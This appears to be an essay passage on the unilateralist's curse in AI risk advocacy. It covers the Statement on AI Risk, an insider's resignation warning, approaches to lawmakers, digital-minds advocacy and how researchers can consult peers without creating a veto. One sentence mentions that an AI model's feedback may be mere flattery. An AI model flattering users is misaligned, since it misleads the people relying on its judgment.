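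According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, the Statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed. This was a form of consultation, and the Center might well have dropped the Statement if most of the early experts had refused to sign. But a list of signatures is a weak check, because readers can't see how many people declined or why.

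Others had held back from such warnings before, though not necessarily because they thought the warnings would do harm. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction risk was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that a statement would do harm. A joint statement also made it safer for each of them to speak.

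Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told The New York Times that the statement was short because a long menu of interventions would dilute the message. In Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), he added that people might object to small details in a longer text. A short sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the particular risks and what to do about them.

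The short sentence also left other people free to decide what it meant. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) says he signed even though he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI is a serious risk like pandemics and nuclear war, but no reason to panic. He was surprised when the New York Times and the BBC ran headlines about experts warning of extinction.

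AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a harsher criticism. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Statement's wording in a speech. She praised American AI companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and AlgorithmWatch reports that she went on to push for weakening much of the EU's AI Act. This doesn't show that the Statement caused either, and getting a leader like her to repeat the sentence was close to what the Center had hoped for. But AlgorithmWatch also attributes the Statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had only signed it. So Krueger and the Center lost control of what the sentence meant to people, and to some extent of who people thought was behind it.

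Krueger doesn't seem to have concluded that warning the public was a mistake. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that informs the public about the risks of AI and organises people around them. But he may regret some of the Statement's effects.

### One person's warning

Jacob Coxon came closer to acting alone. On 9 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that the post soon had more than 170 million views. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for slower development, and President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax.

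It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. He thought recent cyberattacks had made people ready to listen. Fortune (2026) criticised him for offering no emails, specific incidents or proposed legislation. A vague warning from one insider may make the next, better documented one easier to dismiss, and he can't take back a warning that has been viewed 170 million times. However, he was not alone in his claim about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed that the company believes in the risk and put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. If colleagues agreed with Coxon but kept quiet to protect their jobs, their silence was not evidence that he should have kept quiet too.

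In 2026 employees of AI companies also signed a joint letter about developing ways to pace AI progress. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Because people at rival companies had to agree on the wording, the letter was less likely to include one person's mistake, or an unpopular truth. A researcher who knows something specific and alarming may therefore do better to publish it under her own name, with the evidence.

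### Approaching lawmakers

One person can arrange a meeting with a legislator, but passing a law takes many more, and opponents of a bad proposal usually have several chances to attack it. Armstrong had this kind of later check in mind. Krueger was an invited witness in Canada, giving his own views, and a committee that finds a witness unconvincing can call another.

The risk is greater when legislators know nothing about a subject and the first visitor shapes how they see it, or when that visitor claims to speak for the whole field. It is also greater when one office can act without a vote. For example, the proposed letter promising not to prosecute AI companies for agreeing on safety standards would be awkward to withdraw once companies had relied on it.

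Drafting the letter doesn't commit anyone to anything. The United States has so few full-time advocates for AI governance that it may well be unwritten because nobody had time. A researcher who knows the law can write the letter and then ask other advocates whether anyone should send it.

### Advocacy for digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems whose mental states might matter morally, for instance because they could suffer. The digital minds essay names four steps that could backfire if advocates took them too early: starting an AI rights movement, making the subject a regular part of national politics, persuading governments to legislate, and picking fights with people who are indifferent or hostile. Any one organisation could try these on its own, and a bad start might turn people against the cause for a long time.

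In the essay's main example, companies announce a new kind of AI that is much more likely to deserve moral concern. Ten advocacy organisations must decide whether to make it a political issue now. Each judges such questions correctly 90% of the time. Waiting would give the science time to improve and would probably lead to better policies, but those policies might come too late for many of the systems. The essay stipulates that waiting is right. Nine organisations see this, but the tenth doesn't and launches its campaign.

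If the ten organisations judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.9^10, or 35%, so a harmful campaign starts 65% of the time. The essay supposes that each organisation would cut its error rate from 10% to 7% by searching its own reasoning for flaws, and that outside critics would cut it further, to 3%. The chance of avoiding the mistake would rise to 48% with internal review alone and to 74% with both. On these invented figures, most of the improvement comes from the outside critics.

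The example may even understate the risk, because organisations that judge badly or enjoy risk are the most likely to start a campaign that others have declined. They are also likely to run it worse. People also tend to overrate their own ideas.

The essay concludes that this kind of advocacy is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse and that advocates should lean towards acting later than they think best. An organisation that moves long before its peers has some evidence that it is moving too early. But the essay gives no evidence that early campaigns provoke a lasting backlash, and its example works only because it assumes waiting is correct. If early action were right, ten organisations that all leaned towards delay could miss the opportunity. The argument supports consulting others before acting much better than it supports waiting.

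### How to consult, and what it costs

Before taking a step that meets the tests, a researcher should find out who else has considered it. The digital minds essay suggests asking how likely it is that nobody has had the idea and, if others have, why none of them acted. An AI model can help her find flaws in the plan, provided its feedback isn't just flattery, but she can't use it to find out who quietly decided against the step. For that she has to write to people, which takes up time they need for other things in a field short of senior staff. Two or three short messages are easier to justify than a long document sent to everyone.

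Then she should talk to at least one person who declined to take the step, mainly to learn whether that person foresaw harm or was just busy. She shouldn't treat that person's view as a random sample of opinion, because she picked someone who had already decided against it.

If the step still looks good, she can send a short notice to the people most likely to see the harm. It should describe what she plans to do and when, list what she thinks could go wrong, and give a deadline for replies. This delays her by a week or two, and somebody may take the idea. For a dangerous discovery, she should describe the kind of result but leave out the method. The replies will be less informed, but she avoids causing the harm through the notice itself.

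A researcher can often take a smaller step first. She could give a new tool to three safety teams before publishing it, or brief a legislator's staff before proposing a bill. An organisation worried about digital minds could publish a survey of the evidence before launching a movement. The smaller step may achieve less, and it is reversible only if she is prepared to stop, so she should set an end date before anyone's salary depends on continuing.

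A researcher needs a stronger case when informed people object to her plan. The essay on digital minds recommends requiring more confidence and a higher expected value but, as its author admits, gives little guidance on how much more. Its figures can be used to work out a rough scale. Suppose the plan was initially equally likely to be good or bad, and everyone judges correctly 90% of the time. The researcher's favourable view makes the odds 9 to 1 that the plan is good. One independent objection brings the odds back to even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 against.

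Objectors may also settle for a bargain. In one of the essay's examples, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress. They agree to drop both campaigns because each thinks the other's would interfere with its own, and both would rather work patiently with experts than have the two campaigns run at once.

### Keeping consultation from becoming a veto

If a researcher promises to stop whenever anyone objects, she creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one mistaken objector can block useful work. The table uses the essay's ten organisations and varies how many must favour a step before it goes ahead.

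| Organisations that must be in favour | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 65% | almost never |
| Any 2 | 26% | almost never |
| Any 3 | 7% | almost never |
| At least 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All 10 | almost never | 65% |

An organisation that waits until two others support its plan prevents most of the harm, and no single opponent can block the plan. Requiring a majority works better but takes longer to organise. Real organisations make many of the same mistakes, so none of these rules would work as well in practice as in the table. The number of supporters also means little unless we know how many people were asked. With 100 such organisations, a harmful plan would find three supporters more than 99% of the time, which is another reason to be careful about long lists of signatures.

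The researcher can say in her notice that she will treat objections as evidence and that silence after the deadline will not stop her. She should also consider what each objector has to lose. An AI company that opposes a new safety rule may be right, but it would probably oppose a good rule too. When one funder supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, a grantee who asks for its opinion may in effect be asking for permission, even if the funder means only to give advice. She would do well to start with people who don't fund her.

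For a few actions, one person's objection should come close to a veto. If an action could cause an irreversible catastrophe and waiting a month would do little harm, a researcher has enough reason to wait when someone who understands the danger raises a specific objection that nobody has answered. If the delay itself would do serious harm, as it might if AI systems are already suffering, she has to weigh the objection against that harm.
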